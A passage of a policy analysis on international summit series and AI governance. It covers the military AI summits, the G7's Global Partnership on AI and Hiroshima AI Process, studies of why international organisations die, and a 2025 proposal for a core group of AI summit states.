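REAIM's founders have been more cautious. They have set no deadline for a treaty, proposed no ban, and tried to keep the United States and China involved. They might also disagree about a tougher approach. The Netherlands belonged to the core group behind the landmine treaty, while South Korea has never joined, because it relies on mines along its border with North Korea.

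More than 160 states eventually joined the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 and left between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Ukraine, a member, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

### Whom the rules bind

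The withdrawals from the mine ban support the main argument against leadership by middle powers. Middle powers can host talks, draft rules and gather large majorities, but the rules may end up binding only states that do not expect to need the weapon. The five countries kept to the ban while they felt safe and left when they thought mines might help defend them against a neighbour that had never accepted the ban.

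In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control over nuclear command systems that include AI. Every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained. Three of them, France, Britain and Pakistan, endorsed the A Coruña text, which left that demand out.

Rules on military AI may have the same problem. Klare reports that American forces used an AI system called Maven to help identify targets for airstrikes in Iran between February and April 2026. The United States had declined to endorse the A Coruña principles weeks earlier.

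Yet some of the 45 endorsers already build or use weapons that the principles cover. Ukraine uses AI in a major war, and France, Britain, Turkey and South Korea are important arms producers.

How much a few states can achieve alone also depends on what a rule requires. A government that tests its targeting software properly is less likely to hit its own troops or the wrong building, even if no rival does the same. Many of the A Coruña principles are likewise useful even if only a few committed states adopt them. A promise to give up a militarily useful system is more like Schelling's whaling limit, because outsiders gain when members hold back.

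Supporters of the landmine ban reply that it changed the behaviour of countries that never joined. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared, and some non-members stopped making them. Presidents Obama and Biden both limited American use to the Korean Peninsula, which brought US policy close to the treaty. But some of the restraint had other causes. The United States stopped exporting these mines in 1992, before the Ottawa process began. The restraint was also easy to reverse. Trump lifted Obama's limits in 2020, and Biden sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024.

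In military AI too, shared norms could influence countries that have not endorsed them. A company that sells to several endorsing governments may build in the testing and record-keeping they require, then sell the same product elsewhere. American forces often fight alongside allies, who may refuse to act on a target selected by an AI system unless a person has checked it. This influence would depend on endorsing governments writing the norms into contracts and military procedures.

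A military AI treaty would also be harder to verify than the landmine ban. Inspectors can count mines and watch a government destroy them, and members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million. Two drones that look identical may run different software, which their owner can change overnight. Landmines were cheap and common, so a treaty among small and middle-sized states removed many of them. Advanced military AI is concentrated in fewer countries, so an agreement among the same states would cover less of it.

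Governments could still try to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the convention, as they did for landmines. Austria, which drafted the 1997 landmine treaty, sponsored a separate General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025 and was waiting for the outcome of the convention talks before deciding whether to propose a new process. The November agreement gives those talks until 2028, which makes it harder to argue that they have failed. A separate treaty could be stricter because the United States and Russia could not veto it, but they could also ignore it.

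## The G7 and the AI initiatives it started

The G7 has no treaty and no permanent staff, yet it has met every year since 1975. France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States held the first summit at Rambouillet, near Paris. Canada joined in 1976, and what is now the European Union has been represented since 1977. All the leaders who came to Rambouillet left office decades ago, but the founding states are still members. The G7 is therefore good evidence that a series of summits can outlive the politicians who started it, but weaker evidence on whether one can survive losing a leading state, because the G7 has never lost one.

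### Why nobody has to look for a host

France, the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada hosted the first seven summits, in that order. The members have kept to that order ever since, apart from adding a turn for Russia while it belonged to the group, so each government knows years ahead when it will have to host. At their meeting in Paris in May 2026, the digital ministers ended their declaration (G7, 2026) by welcoming the American presidency of 2027.

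For one year, the government holding the G7 presidency does the work a secretariat would otherwise do. It chooses the priorities, chairs the ministers' meetings and pays for the summit. According to Bailin, the sherpas meet several times a year to follow up on the last summit, find out what each leader can accept and draft the next text. Each sherpa has one deputy for finance and another for foreign affairs. The same few governments meet every year, so when a country takes over the presidency, its officials already know the work and the people.

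In the AI summit series, each government can hope that another will volunteer to host. G7 members instead take turns, each hosting once every seven years. If a member refused, everyone would know it had skipped its turn, and it could hardly expect the others to keep hosting. This makes the G7 the clearest example of a core group, with a defined membership and agreed tasks.

A small group that keeps meeting can also make bargains in which every member gives something up. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Germany agreed to run a larger budget deficit, Japan agreed to spend more on public works, and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Each government would have preferred the others to act without it. Bailin argues that they kept their promises because they had published them and would have to face one another at the next summit. When stock markets crashed in October 1987, the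 seven countries agreed on a response by telephone. Most of Bailin's examples are successes, however, so they show that the G7 can cooperate but not how often it does.

Rotating the presidency gives each G7 summit a host, but it can't fully explain the group's survival, because the G20 also rotates its presidency. Six leaders, including those of the United States, China and Russia, skipped the G20's Johannesburg summit in November 2025. *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026) reports that every member's leader has attended every G7 summit. Leaders probably keep coming because the group is so small that an absence would be embarrassing.

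### The summit under strain

Russia joined the summits gradually in the 1990s, and the group became the G8. The original seven still held some meetings without Russia, especially on finance, which later made it easier to return to the old format. In March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the seven leaders met in The Hague during the Nuclear Security Summit and suspended Russia from the group. Russia had been due to host the June summit in Sochi, but the seven met in Brussels instead, and Germany took over the presidency in 2015 as planned. The suspension ended the seven leaders' regular meeting with the Russian president, though that meeting had not prevented the annexation.

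The 2018 dispute was among the members themselves. All seven leaders had agreed on a communiqué at Charlevoix, Canada, when President Donald Trump left early. After the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, criticised American tariffs at a press conference, Trump announced on Twitter that the United States no longer endorsed the text. France held the next presidency and gave up on a long communiqué. At Biarritz in 2019, the leaders issued a one-page declaration and some shorter texts on particular subjects. Kirton counted 71 commitments there, less than half the average for G7 summits.

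The United States held the G7 presidency in 2020. The leaders met by video in March, but Trump cancelled the June summit at Camp David because of the pandemic. He later proposed an autumn summit with extra guests, which never took place. In his record of perfect attendance, Kirton generously counts a virtual meeting as that year's summit. Britain still took over the presidency on 1 January 2021 and hosted a summit in Cornwall that June, without anyone having to step in to keep the series going. By contrast, when Mexico failed to host the London Process, the other governments had to find a replacement.

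France hosted the Évian summit from 15 to 17 June 2026. Trump stayed for all three days, and the leaders agreed on nine documents. *What to know about the G7 summit Trump is attending in France* (Leicester, 2026) had reported analysts' speculation that he might leave early. Twelve days before the summit, he had raised tariffs on all the other members. Bailin predicted in 2001 that if the group ever broke up, the cause would probably be internal, and gave protectionism as an example.

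President Emmanuel Macron had planned the summit with this in mind. According to Kirton, he added subjects that Trump liked, such as drug trafficking and migrant smuggling, and left out those that Trump disliked. Focus 2030, a French group that follows development policy, notes that climate change and gender equality disappeared from the texts. The leaders made no commitments on the new tariffs. They affirmed democracy and human rights four times, compared with an average of 33 at earlier summits. Euronews (2026) pointed out that they wanted "specific policies" on economic imbalances, one of Macron's original priorities, but did not say what those policies should be.

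Kirton still calls Évian a strong performance, partly because the leaders made 172 commitments, compared with a long-term average of 154. His method counts a promise to share good practice the same as a promise of weapons for Ukraine. The comparison with the long-term average also leaves out a recent fall. According to *G7 France* (2026), which Kirton edited with Madeline Koch, the Hiroshima summit of 2023 produced 653 commitments and the Apulia summit of 2024 produced 469. The 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, produced 150. The G7 has clearly kept its continuity, but its members have recently done so by attempting less.

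### The Global Partnership on AI

G7 ministers first proposed international governance of AI in Takamatsu, Japan, in 2016. Canada took up the idea during its 2018 G7 presidency and, with France, proposed an International Panel on AI, modelled on the UN's panel of climate scientists. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) explains that the proposal served both governments' domestic interests, since Montreal was a centre of AI research and Macron wanted France to become an AI power.

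At Biarritz, every G7 member except the United States supported the panel. The United States joined in 2020, partly to influence the project and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel, so the founders changed the name to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). GPAI began in June 2020, the month the Camp David summit should have taken place.

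GPAI had 15 founding members, including India and Singapore, and 29 by 2024. Its secretariat was at the OECD in Paris, but working groups of experts from universities, companies and civil society did most of the substantive work. Their subjects included data governance and the future of work. Two centres, CEIMIA in Montreal and the research institute Inria in Paris, organised these groups. Canada and France each paid for their own centre, and Japan later funded a third in Tokyo.

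Brookings blames this structure for much of GPAI's trouble. Other members saw that the two founders controlled the work, and they had no clear way to contribute to it. Britain and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul AI summit without this problem, but that was a single event.

The structure also made it hard to share the cost. Governments can pay dues to an international organisation, but they find it nearly impossible to give money to another government's research centre. The founders had attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be minimal or voluntary. The resulting uncertainty led to frequent staff changes.

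Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. GPAI's merger plan (2024) lists the existing contribution to the secretariat as €54,000, apparently per member. If all 29 members had paid that much, the total would have been about €1.6 million, not counting what the three governments spent on their centres.

Members also disagreed about GPAI's purpose. Many of its experts thought they had joined to recommend policies. The United States and some large European countries insisted that officials would make policy elsewhere, including at the OECD, and wanted practical tools from GPAI. The experts became frustrated and produced few useful results. Meanwhile, the OECD's expert network helped it write a definition of AI and start tracking AI incidents. Brookings is enthusiastic about the OECD throughout, so it may overstate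 the contrast. Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024) gives another reason: GPAI got weak support from the United States and little involvement from China, the two main sources of AI technology.

The OECD's agreement to host GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023, and negotiations on a new one failed. Members extended the old one to 30 June 2024. A working group, initially of 18 members, then offered two options: a secretariat outside the OECD, or a merger with the OECD's work on AI. In March GPAI's executive council chose the merger. It approved the final plan on 26 June, four days before the extension ran out.

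Ministers announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 July. According to the OECD (2024), the new partnership kept the GPAI name and began with 44 countries: the OECD's 38 members plus India, Serbia, Argentina, Brazil, Singapore and Senegal. Under the plan, all 44 have equal rights and decide by consensus at a plenary that meets at least twice a year. OECD members pay through the organisation's core budget, and the others would pay €20,000 a year at first.

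Canada and France still pay for their centres but have given up most of their control over GPAI. The centres can propose projects, but they attend the plenary as observers and need its approval to publish anything as GPAI's work. Science|Business describes GPAI as having become just another programme at the OECD.

GPAI fits poorly with the strong claim that a series ends or loses its purpose when its leading states withdraw. Macron and Trudeau were both still in office when it merged, and they met privately about its future at the G7 summit in Italy that June. Both governments were still funding their centres. Under Olson's theory, the other members should have been content to let them pay. But members that had no say in the work had little reason to promote it, and GPAI lost momentum while its founders were still committed.

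### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan started the second initiative during its 2023 presidency without creating a new organisation for it. At the Hiroshima summit in May, the leaders told their ministers to develop an international framework for advanced AI. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit began, the leaders issued guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by an AI policy research group.

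The code sets out 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. For example, developers should test their systems for risks before and after release, publish the systems' capabilities and limits, share information about incidents, and help people recognise AI-generated content. The code includes no penalties for companies that ignore it.

In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The OECD tested a questionnaire in mid-2024 and opened the scheme to companies in February 2025, three days before the Paris AI summit. Companies describe how they carry out the 11 actions, and the OECD publishes their reports. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Each report is a company's own account of its practices, which readers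 can compare with its competitors' accounts.

Each host seems to have recruited companies from its own country. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 early participants, seven Japanese and six American. The OECD (2026) released a simpler version of the questionnaire in Paris in May 2026, during France's presidency, and more than 50 organisations promised to use it. Many of them are French, including the operator of the Paris metro. The list also includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and a preparatory school. The OECD wanted smaller organisations to take part, so the longer list does not necessarily mean better information about the most capable systems.

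| Summit | President | Commitments by leaders | What leaders did about the Hiroshima process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Japan | 653 | Launched it |
| Apulia, 2024 | Italy | 469 | Promised a reporting scheme with the OECD |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Canada | 150 | Promised to use its results to build trust in AI |
| Évian, 2026 | France | 172 | Did not mention it |

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the G7 leaders' texts at Évian did not refer to the Hiroshima process. Although the leaders left it out, the G7's digital ministers had commended the new questionnaire less than three weeks earlier and called the scheme a key platform for making companies' approaches to AI risk more consistent. At Kananaskis, the leaders had mentioned both the Hiroshima process and GPAI in their statement on AI.

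On the last day, the leaders met the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for the first time at a G7 summit. Three days before the summit began, the American government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide. Bitter (2026) argues in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that this made the other members more worried about depending on the United States. The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They may have considered access to these models more urgent than how companies managed risks.

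It is easy to overstate what the G7 leaders agreed on AI. In their call on online safety, the passage about sharing data and common standards for assessing AI models concerns effects on children, but Bitter quotes it as if it applied generally. Kirton counts only ten commitments on AI, all in that call. That is a little harsh, because the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They also asked the G7's cyber experts to share more information about the most advanced models.

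Rotation guarantees that the G7 will have a next president, but that president does not have to continue their predecessor's work. The leaders made 70 commitments on AI and quantum technology at Kananaskis and reaffirmed none of them at Évian. A subject stays on the leaders' agenda only if later presidents want it there, and even then another member's opposition can lead them to drop it. Macron, for instance, may well have wanted to include climate change, but he also wanted Trump to stay for the whole summit.

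If the G7 leaders drop a subject, a standing body has to carry on the work. For the Hiroshima process that body is the OECD, which planned to analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026. Japan, the original sponsor, also still supports the process. It set up a Friends Group for supportive governments in 2024, which had 53 countries by that September, according to Brookings. In May 2026 its representative urged the other ministers to bring in more developing countries, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). Because Japan is still involved, it is too early to tell whether the OECD would keep the process going without Japan's support.

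### The OECD as a permanent home

Both initiatives now belong to the same programme. According to the OECD, GPAI's ministers and heads of delegation have named wider participation in the Hiroshima reports as one of their priorities for the partnership. The OECD's AI principles, adopted in 2019, also grew out of G7 discussions and became the basis for the G20's principles. In each case, G7 governments prompted the work and the OECD provided the staff, budget and procedures that the G7 lacks.

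This arrangement suits definitions, surveys and company reports, which specialists can produce without much attention from leaders, but it is less effective at getting companies or governments to do things they would rather avoid. The IAEA's nuclear security conferences drew fewer pledges than the leaders' summits had. Similarly, an AI company would lose little by sending the OECD a vague report if no president or prime minister was going to ask about it.

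Membership also limits GPAI. Its members admit new countries by consensus, so any one of them can block a country. China is not a member, and OECD officials would not comment on whether it might join. The OECD also depends on dues from the same rich countries that run the G7. That support looks fairly safe for now, since Kirton lists the OECD among the few international organisations that the United States and other G7 members have not retreated from.

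The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. Its representatives joined the other ministers in praising the Hiroshima reports in May 2026. But Kirton reports that the American government planned few ministerial meetings and a short agenda for the G20, which it led in 2026. If it runs the G7 the same way, the digital ministers may not meet, and the OECD would have to continue the reports without them.

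## What the cases have in common and where they differ

None of the six summit series compared below has a permanent staff, and only the G7 has a rule for choosing hosts. The Downing Street Accord has no column in the table because it dealt with single meetings in three of these series.

| | AI summits | Nuclear Security Summits | London Process | Military AI summits | Summit for Democracy | G7 |
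|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Britain, 2023 | United States, 2010 | Britain, 2011 | Netherlands and South Korea, 2023 | United States, 2021 | Six governments, 1975 |
| States doing most of the work | Six hosts for six meetings; one or two states on technical work | One, with two other hosts | Britain, then the Netherlands | Two | One | Seven, in turn |
| When the founder's government changed | Britain continued the technical work | The series had already ended | Conservatives led Britain throughout | Both founders carried on | The series stopped | Members carried on, many times |
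| Great-power support | US and China signed in 2023 and 2026; only China in 2025 | US led; Russia left | Russia and China attended but disagreed with Britain on rules | US and China did not endorse the 2026 text | US only, until 2025 | US is a member; members suspended Russia in 2014 |
| Rule for choosing hosts | None | None | None | None | None | Fixed rotation |
| Permanent staff | None | None | None | None | None | None |
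| Did meetings continue? | Yes, with hosts until 2028 | No, ended in 2016 as expected | No, none after 2017 | Yes, next in 2027 | No, none after 2024 | Yes, since 1975 |
| What work survives | Scientific report, joint tests | Uranium removals, amended treaty, IAEA conferences | Global Forum on Cyber Expertise | UN resolutions and talks | Little | Two AI initiatives at the OECD |

### Testing the three forms of the claim

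The weak form of the claim, that somebody must always host, explains little because it is true of all six series. A series without a hosting rule can run out of hosts, as the London Process did, but it doesn't always.

The evidence is better for the middle form of the claim, that a few states do most of the work. A large group did not share the work equally in any of the six series. One to three governments did most of it in the nuclear, cyberspace, democracy and military AI summits, and the same seven have taken turns running the G7 for half a century. The main exception is the hosting of the AI summits. These counts may miss governments that drafted texts out of public view.

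The cases give mixed support to the strong form of the claim, that a series ends or loses its purpose when its leading states withdraw. The Summit for Democracy fits it best, although South Korea, the obvious successor, was in a political crisis at the same time. The nuclear summits fit less clearly. The United States ended them itself, partly because it thought much of the job was done, and the group meant to continue their work faded while the United States was still a member. The London Process continued after Britain pulled back and ended when nobody took over from the Dutch.

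The series that are still running provide little evidence about the strong form of the claim, because neither the G7 nor the military AI summits have lost a founder. The AI summits had already moved away from safety before Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, and the network of AI institutes held two joint tests without the Americans. The Global Partnership on AI, by contrast, lost momentum even though Canada and France kept funding it, which shows that committed leaders are not enough, though they may be necessary.

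These cases better fit the more modest claim that a series needs at least one committed state at any given time, though not necessarily the founder. The Dutch played that role in the London Process. This claim is harder to refute, because once a series has ended, it is easy to conclude that nobody was committed enough. Commitment therefore has to be defined by things observable before a series ends, such as money, staff or an offer to host.

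### Other possible causes

A series may also end because its subject has lost urgency. If so, we would expect governments to be doing less about the subject elsewhere too. This explanation fits the nuclear summits reasonably well, since attention to nuclear security had peaked several years before the last one. It does not fit the London Process, because governments and companies kept starting new projects on cyberspace after the conferences stopped. For the Summit for Democracy, it is hard to distinguish from the loss of a leader, because it was mainly the American government that lost interest.

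Worsening relations between the great powers explain why some countries stopped attending better than they explain why meetings stopped. The last nuclear summit went ahead without Russia, and the military AI summits got another host even though neither the United States nor China had endorsed the latest text. Russia and China already disagreed with Britain about cyberspace when the London Process began, so that disagreement alone can't explain why the series ended six years later. The clearest exception is the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which stopped meeting when the United States and Russia, which led it, fell out.

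A UN process might also make a summit series unnecessary. This may be partly why the London Process ended, but its conferences had run alongside UN talks for years, and the military AI summits still do. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance could now make the AI summits unnecessary too.

Or a series may have done its job, although only the nuclear summits come close to this, and even their work was incomplete.

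Together with a leader's withdrawal, that makes five possible causes. Each can be present or absent, which gives 32 combinations, but only three of the six series have ended. The causes also affect one another, since a quarrel between great powers may make a leading state lose interest. A few chosen cases can show that an explanation fails in a particular instance, but they cannot separate the effects of the causes or show how much each one matters in general.

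### Larger studies of survival and death

Political scientists have looked for general patterns in much larger samples, mostly of formal organisations with a permanent secretariat. These organisations end more often than many scholars had assumed. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 organisations that governments created between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 (39%) no longer existed by 2015. Those with a large and varied membership tended to last longer, as did those with several broad functions. She thinks this is because they could shift their activities when trouble affected one region or subject.

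*What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) compares calm and turbulent periods. Organisations died at a rate of 35% per decade between 1914 and 1923, but only 6% between 1979 and 1988. Young organisations were especially vulnerable. From 1939 to 1949, those less than ten years old died at a rate of 55%, about twice the overall rate. Over the two centuries the paper covers, security organisations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, such as those setting standards for weights and measures.

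Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, asked what protects an organisation from these pressures. They studied a sample of 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014. By 2014, 89 were still operating and 36 had stopped operating. Governments had replaced another 16 with new organisations and merged nine into existing ones.

Staff size had the clearest connection with survival. Depending on the model, Debre and Dijkstra's estimates imply that organisations with more than 50 permanent staff died at between a tenth and a quarter of the rate of smaller ones. Only four of the larger organisations died, including the League of Nations. Wars between members, the distribution of power among them, and treaty clauses that gave an organisation more flexibility made no significant difference.

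The result on power counts against the idea that organisations depend on a dominant state, but does not refute it. A study with only 36 organisational deaths can easily miss a real effect. Debre and Dijkstra also acknowledge that major powers may invest most in the organisations they value most, in which case a large staff partly reflects those states' commitment.

The staffing records are also incomplete. Exact numbers existed for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were for those that had failed. If the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff, Debre and Dijkstra counted the organisation as small, which may have exaggerated the link between small staffs and failure.

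von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, tested something closer to the strong claim. They studied withdrawals from 532 organisations since 1909. On average, a withdrawal did not make an organisation more likely to die, and even the loss of several members had no strong connection with its death. But the risk rose when a founding member left.

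When an economically powerful member left, by contrast, the organisation was more likely to survive. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas' case studies suggest that the remaining members sometimes carried out reforms or became more united, and that the powerful state sometimes returned. A founding member may not have led the organisation, so this is an inexact test of the claim about a vanguard, but it suggests losing the richest participant may do less harm than losing a founder.

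Survival is a low standard, because an organisation can exist without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 organisations for economic integration between 1948 and 2013. She counted an organisation as alive if it met at least once a year and its members traded as much as a standard economic model predicted from their size, distance and other circumstances. If it kept meeting but its members traded less than predicted, she called it a "zombie". About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

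Zombie organisations keep operating but make little progress. Trade is only a rough measure of an organisation's success, since many other things affect it. But if Gray is even roughly right, a study that counts only the organisations that shut down will miss most of the failures.

Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if their secretariats could act independently and were in cities where people wanted to work. She used the city's appeal as a proxy for staff quality. For example, the Caribbean Community, whose secretariat is in Georgetown, Guyana, commissioned a report that described difficulty attracting applicants for senior posts.

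Informal bodies are closer to summits. In *Concert Governance*, Hagebölling (2021) uses data from Vabulas and Snidal on 149 informal intergovernmental organisations created between 1815 and 2017. Of these, 94 remained informal, 36 had acquired a treaty, a permanent secretariat or both, and 19 had ended without a replacement.

Comparing the 13% of informal bodies that died with the 39% of formal organisations is misleading. The number of informal bodies more than quadrupled in about thirty years, so many of them had had little time to fail. Vabulas and Snidal also count a body as dead only after ten years without activity, so the London Process would not count as dead until November 2027.

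### How far these findings apply to summits

The datasets on formal organisations include only bodies with a secretariat, which rules out summit series, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni explicitly excludes ad hoc conferences. Most summit series fit even the informal category imperfectly. Vabulas and Snidal place the G8 at the most institutionalised end of that category because of the group's well-rehearsed routines, whereas the AI summits don't even have a fixed membership. The findings therefore apply to summits only if the reasons behind them also apply to summits.

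The weakness of young organisations probably does apply to summits. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni attributes it to their limited experience and to other institutions not yet having adapted to working with them. A new summit series has both problems. The nuclear, cyberspace and democracy summits all ended within about six years of their first meeting.

Technical organisations die less often than others, which also seems relevant because much of the work that has outlived or run alongside the summits is specialised, such as advice on network security or the testing of AI systems. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, technical organisations often meet practical needs that continue during a crisis, and their work affects the balance of power less. The American absence from the joint tests suggests that testing advanced AI may be harder to keep out of politics.

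Wide participation probably protects AI summits much less than it protects large international organisations. Many countries have set up permanent diplomatic missions to these organisations, or national agencies to carry out their decisions, so they have a stake in keeping the organisations going. A government that sends delegates to a two-day summit has made no comparable investment.

The finding about founding members is harder to apply to summits. Researchers can count departures from treaty organisations because states formally announce them, but a state can leave a summit series gradually or only in part. Britain no longer helps to run the AI summits but still supports the scientific report, so it is unclear whether it should count as having left.

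An organisation's work often continues after the organisation ends. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) examined 26 major organisations that had ended and found that legal arrangements, institutions or assets had carried over in 21 cases. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, for instance, continued the work of the International Institute of Agriculture. A summit series has no treaty, buildings or staff to hand over, so its work needs to move to another body, preferably before the meetings stop. The Dutch arranged this for capacity building on cyberspace two years before the last London Process conference.

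### Can a secretariat replace committed states?

A secretariat can take over much of the routine work that committed states do, and it can probably help a summit series continue. There is little evidence that it can get governments to do more than they want to.

Some of the routine work doesn't require a secretariat. According to Hagebölling, the G20 organises itself through a troika of hosts, sherpas with their own teams, and information technology. He argues that these arrangements can help governments negotiate, share information and trade concessions across subjects. But an informal body has no staff independent of its members, so it will struggle to raise subjects they neglect or to enforce what they agree. Independent staff are therefore most useful for checking promises.

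Many informal bodies have eventually acquired a secretariat. In Hagebölling's figures, 32 of the 36 that became more formal acquired one. China, Japan and South Korea created one for their three-way summit in 2010, after expanding its mandate. The G20 has rejected a secretariat more than once, even though its agenda has grown greatly.

Staff can also help an organisation survive the loss of a major supporter, usually by finding others. Debre and Dijkstra give the example of the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, whose staff lobbied other governments to pay more after the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the agency. The agency still depended on governments for its money.

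The Bank for International Settlements is a more extreme example of survival. Seven countries founded it in 1930 to oversee Germany's war reparations, which ended two years later. In 1944, an international conference at Bretton Woods called for the bank to be liquidated, as the United States wanted. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, it survived partly because it had its own income and because European central bankers found it useful and lobbied to keep it. This is good evidence against the strong claim as applied to formal organisations, since the bank survived the loss of its main purpose and the opposition of the world's most powerful country. However, a secretariat for a summit series would probably not have its own income.

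Staff have a harder time providing momentum. All the organizations Gray calls zombies had a secretariat at some point, but it did not keep them productive. Likewise, the IAEA's staff could not make its nuclear security conferences match the leaders' summits.

*Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) recommends finding out whether an organisation lacks political demand or the capacity to do its work before trying to reform it. More staff can help with a lack of capacity, but if governments no longer want the organisation's work, it needs renewed political commitment. Gray also warns against treating stagnation as failure, because an organisation that continues to meet preserves knowledge and working arrangements that governments can use when political conditions improve. This may be the best argument for giving a summit series a small secretariat. It would not restore leaders'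 interest, but it could save their successors from starting again.

### Small groups, large groups and what each gives up

Leadership by a few states causes resentment among those left out. Norway was not a member of the G20, and in 2010 its foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called it "a self-appointed group" in an interview with *Der Spiegel* and compared it to the great powers that redrew the map at the Congress of Vienna. Kahler (2026) writes in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century* that many governments insist on large forums because they do not want an oligarchy of powerful states to make the important decisions.

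Excluding countries matters more when the small group later needs their cooperation. The nuclear summits' short guest list became a problem when participants wanted the IAEA's other members to build on their work. The AI institutes can run a joint test without anyone else's approval, so resentment from excluded countries affects them less. It would matter more if the institutes wanted governments around the world to adopt their methods.

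Complaints about exclusion can have causes other than the size of the group. Russia objected to a few countries leading the nuclear summits while co-chairing the Global Initiative with the United States. Members can also feel excluded, as they did in the Global Partnership on AI. Founders can reduce resentment among outsiders by letting them join later, as the supporters of the landmine ban did.

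Groups often lose focus as they grow, but their size is not necessarily the cause. The AI summits and the London Process both drifted from their original subjects as they grew, but the host also changed each time, and there is no sign that newcomers forced France to move the AI summit away from safety. Small groups can also drop difficult subjects, as the G7's leaders did with climate change at Évian.

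Decision-making rules may matter more than the number of participants. Kahler blames consensus for much of the delay and deadlock in large forums, citing the failed Doha round of world trade talks. Iran's objection to the 2024 nuclear security declaration had the same effect. A large meeting can avoid this problem and keep its focus by letting willing countries make joint pledges, as the nuclear summits did. However, countries that don't sign have no obligations.

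Debre and Dijkstra found that formal organisations that used majority voting were more likely to die in their first ten years or so than those that required consensus, but less likely to die later. They suggest that voting coalitions may take time to settle. If so, majority voting would be less helpful to a summit series that is only three years old.

Making a summit series more durable may also make it less focused. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data suggest that a varied membership and broad purposes help formal organisations survive. If the same is true of summits, a host who invites more countries and adds more subjects could help the series survive but move it further from its original purpose. The governments that care most about advanced AI would then have less reason to keep working on it, even if it was otherwise doing well.

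## Proposals for a standing core group, and the rival groups now forming

The fullest plan for making the AI summits less dependent on each host would divide each summit in two, to keep both the wide membership and the original subject. Velasco and colleagues published it in January 2025, a month before the Paris summit. Its 30 authors included Henry de Zoete, who had led Britain's preparations for Bletchley, and Duncan Snidal, the critic of hegemonic stability theory. Not all of them agreed with every recommendation.

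### How the plan would work

Under the plan, Track 1 would deal only with the governance of advanced AI, including cross-border risks and differences between national rules. A core group of governments would run it, and the leading AI companies would take part, possibly as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would discuss how AI could serve the public. Under the plan, governments would concentrate on Track 1 when they negotiated declarations.

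The early summits had already worked a little like this. At Bletchley, ministers from every invited country met on the first day, and a smaller group of leaders met on the second and agreed on a separate statement about safety testing. The same leaders' group met again during the Seoul summit.

The plan lists 16 possible members for the core group. Eleven of them signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul: the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union. The other five are China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. The plan proposes choosing members by criteria such as a country's AI capabilities, its experts, its regulations and whether it has jurisdiction over leading developers. The group would review these criteria from time to time.

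| Part of the plan | Proposal of January 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | A core group for advanced AI and a wider track | One broad summit, with no core group |
| Choice of host | Core members bid and vote two years ahead, rotating between regions if possible | Governments volunteer; hosts known until 2028 |
| Agenda | A committee of core members keeps a roadmap for several years; the host sets the wider track | The host sets the agenda |
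| Handover | A troika | Informal cooperation between hosts |
| Staff | A small permanent team alongside the host's own | No permanent team |
| Meetings | A summit every year, with a technical meeting of the core group in between | 16 months between New Delhi and Geneva; no regular technical meeting of a core group |

Under the plan, governments would name the next three hosts and start setting up the secretariat within six months. Governments took about a year after Paris to settle on three hosts, and they have not set up a secretariat. In their July 2026 review, Velasco and colleagues again asked for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, a coordinated agenda and technical meetings. Their summary does not repeat the call for bidding, perhaps because hosts have come forward without it. So far governments have adopted the part of the plan about naming hosts in advance, which takes no power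 away from a host.

### How the parts would have fared

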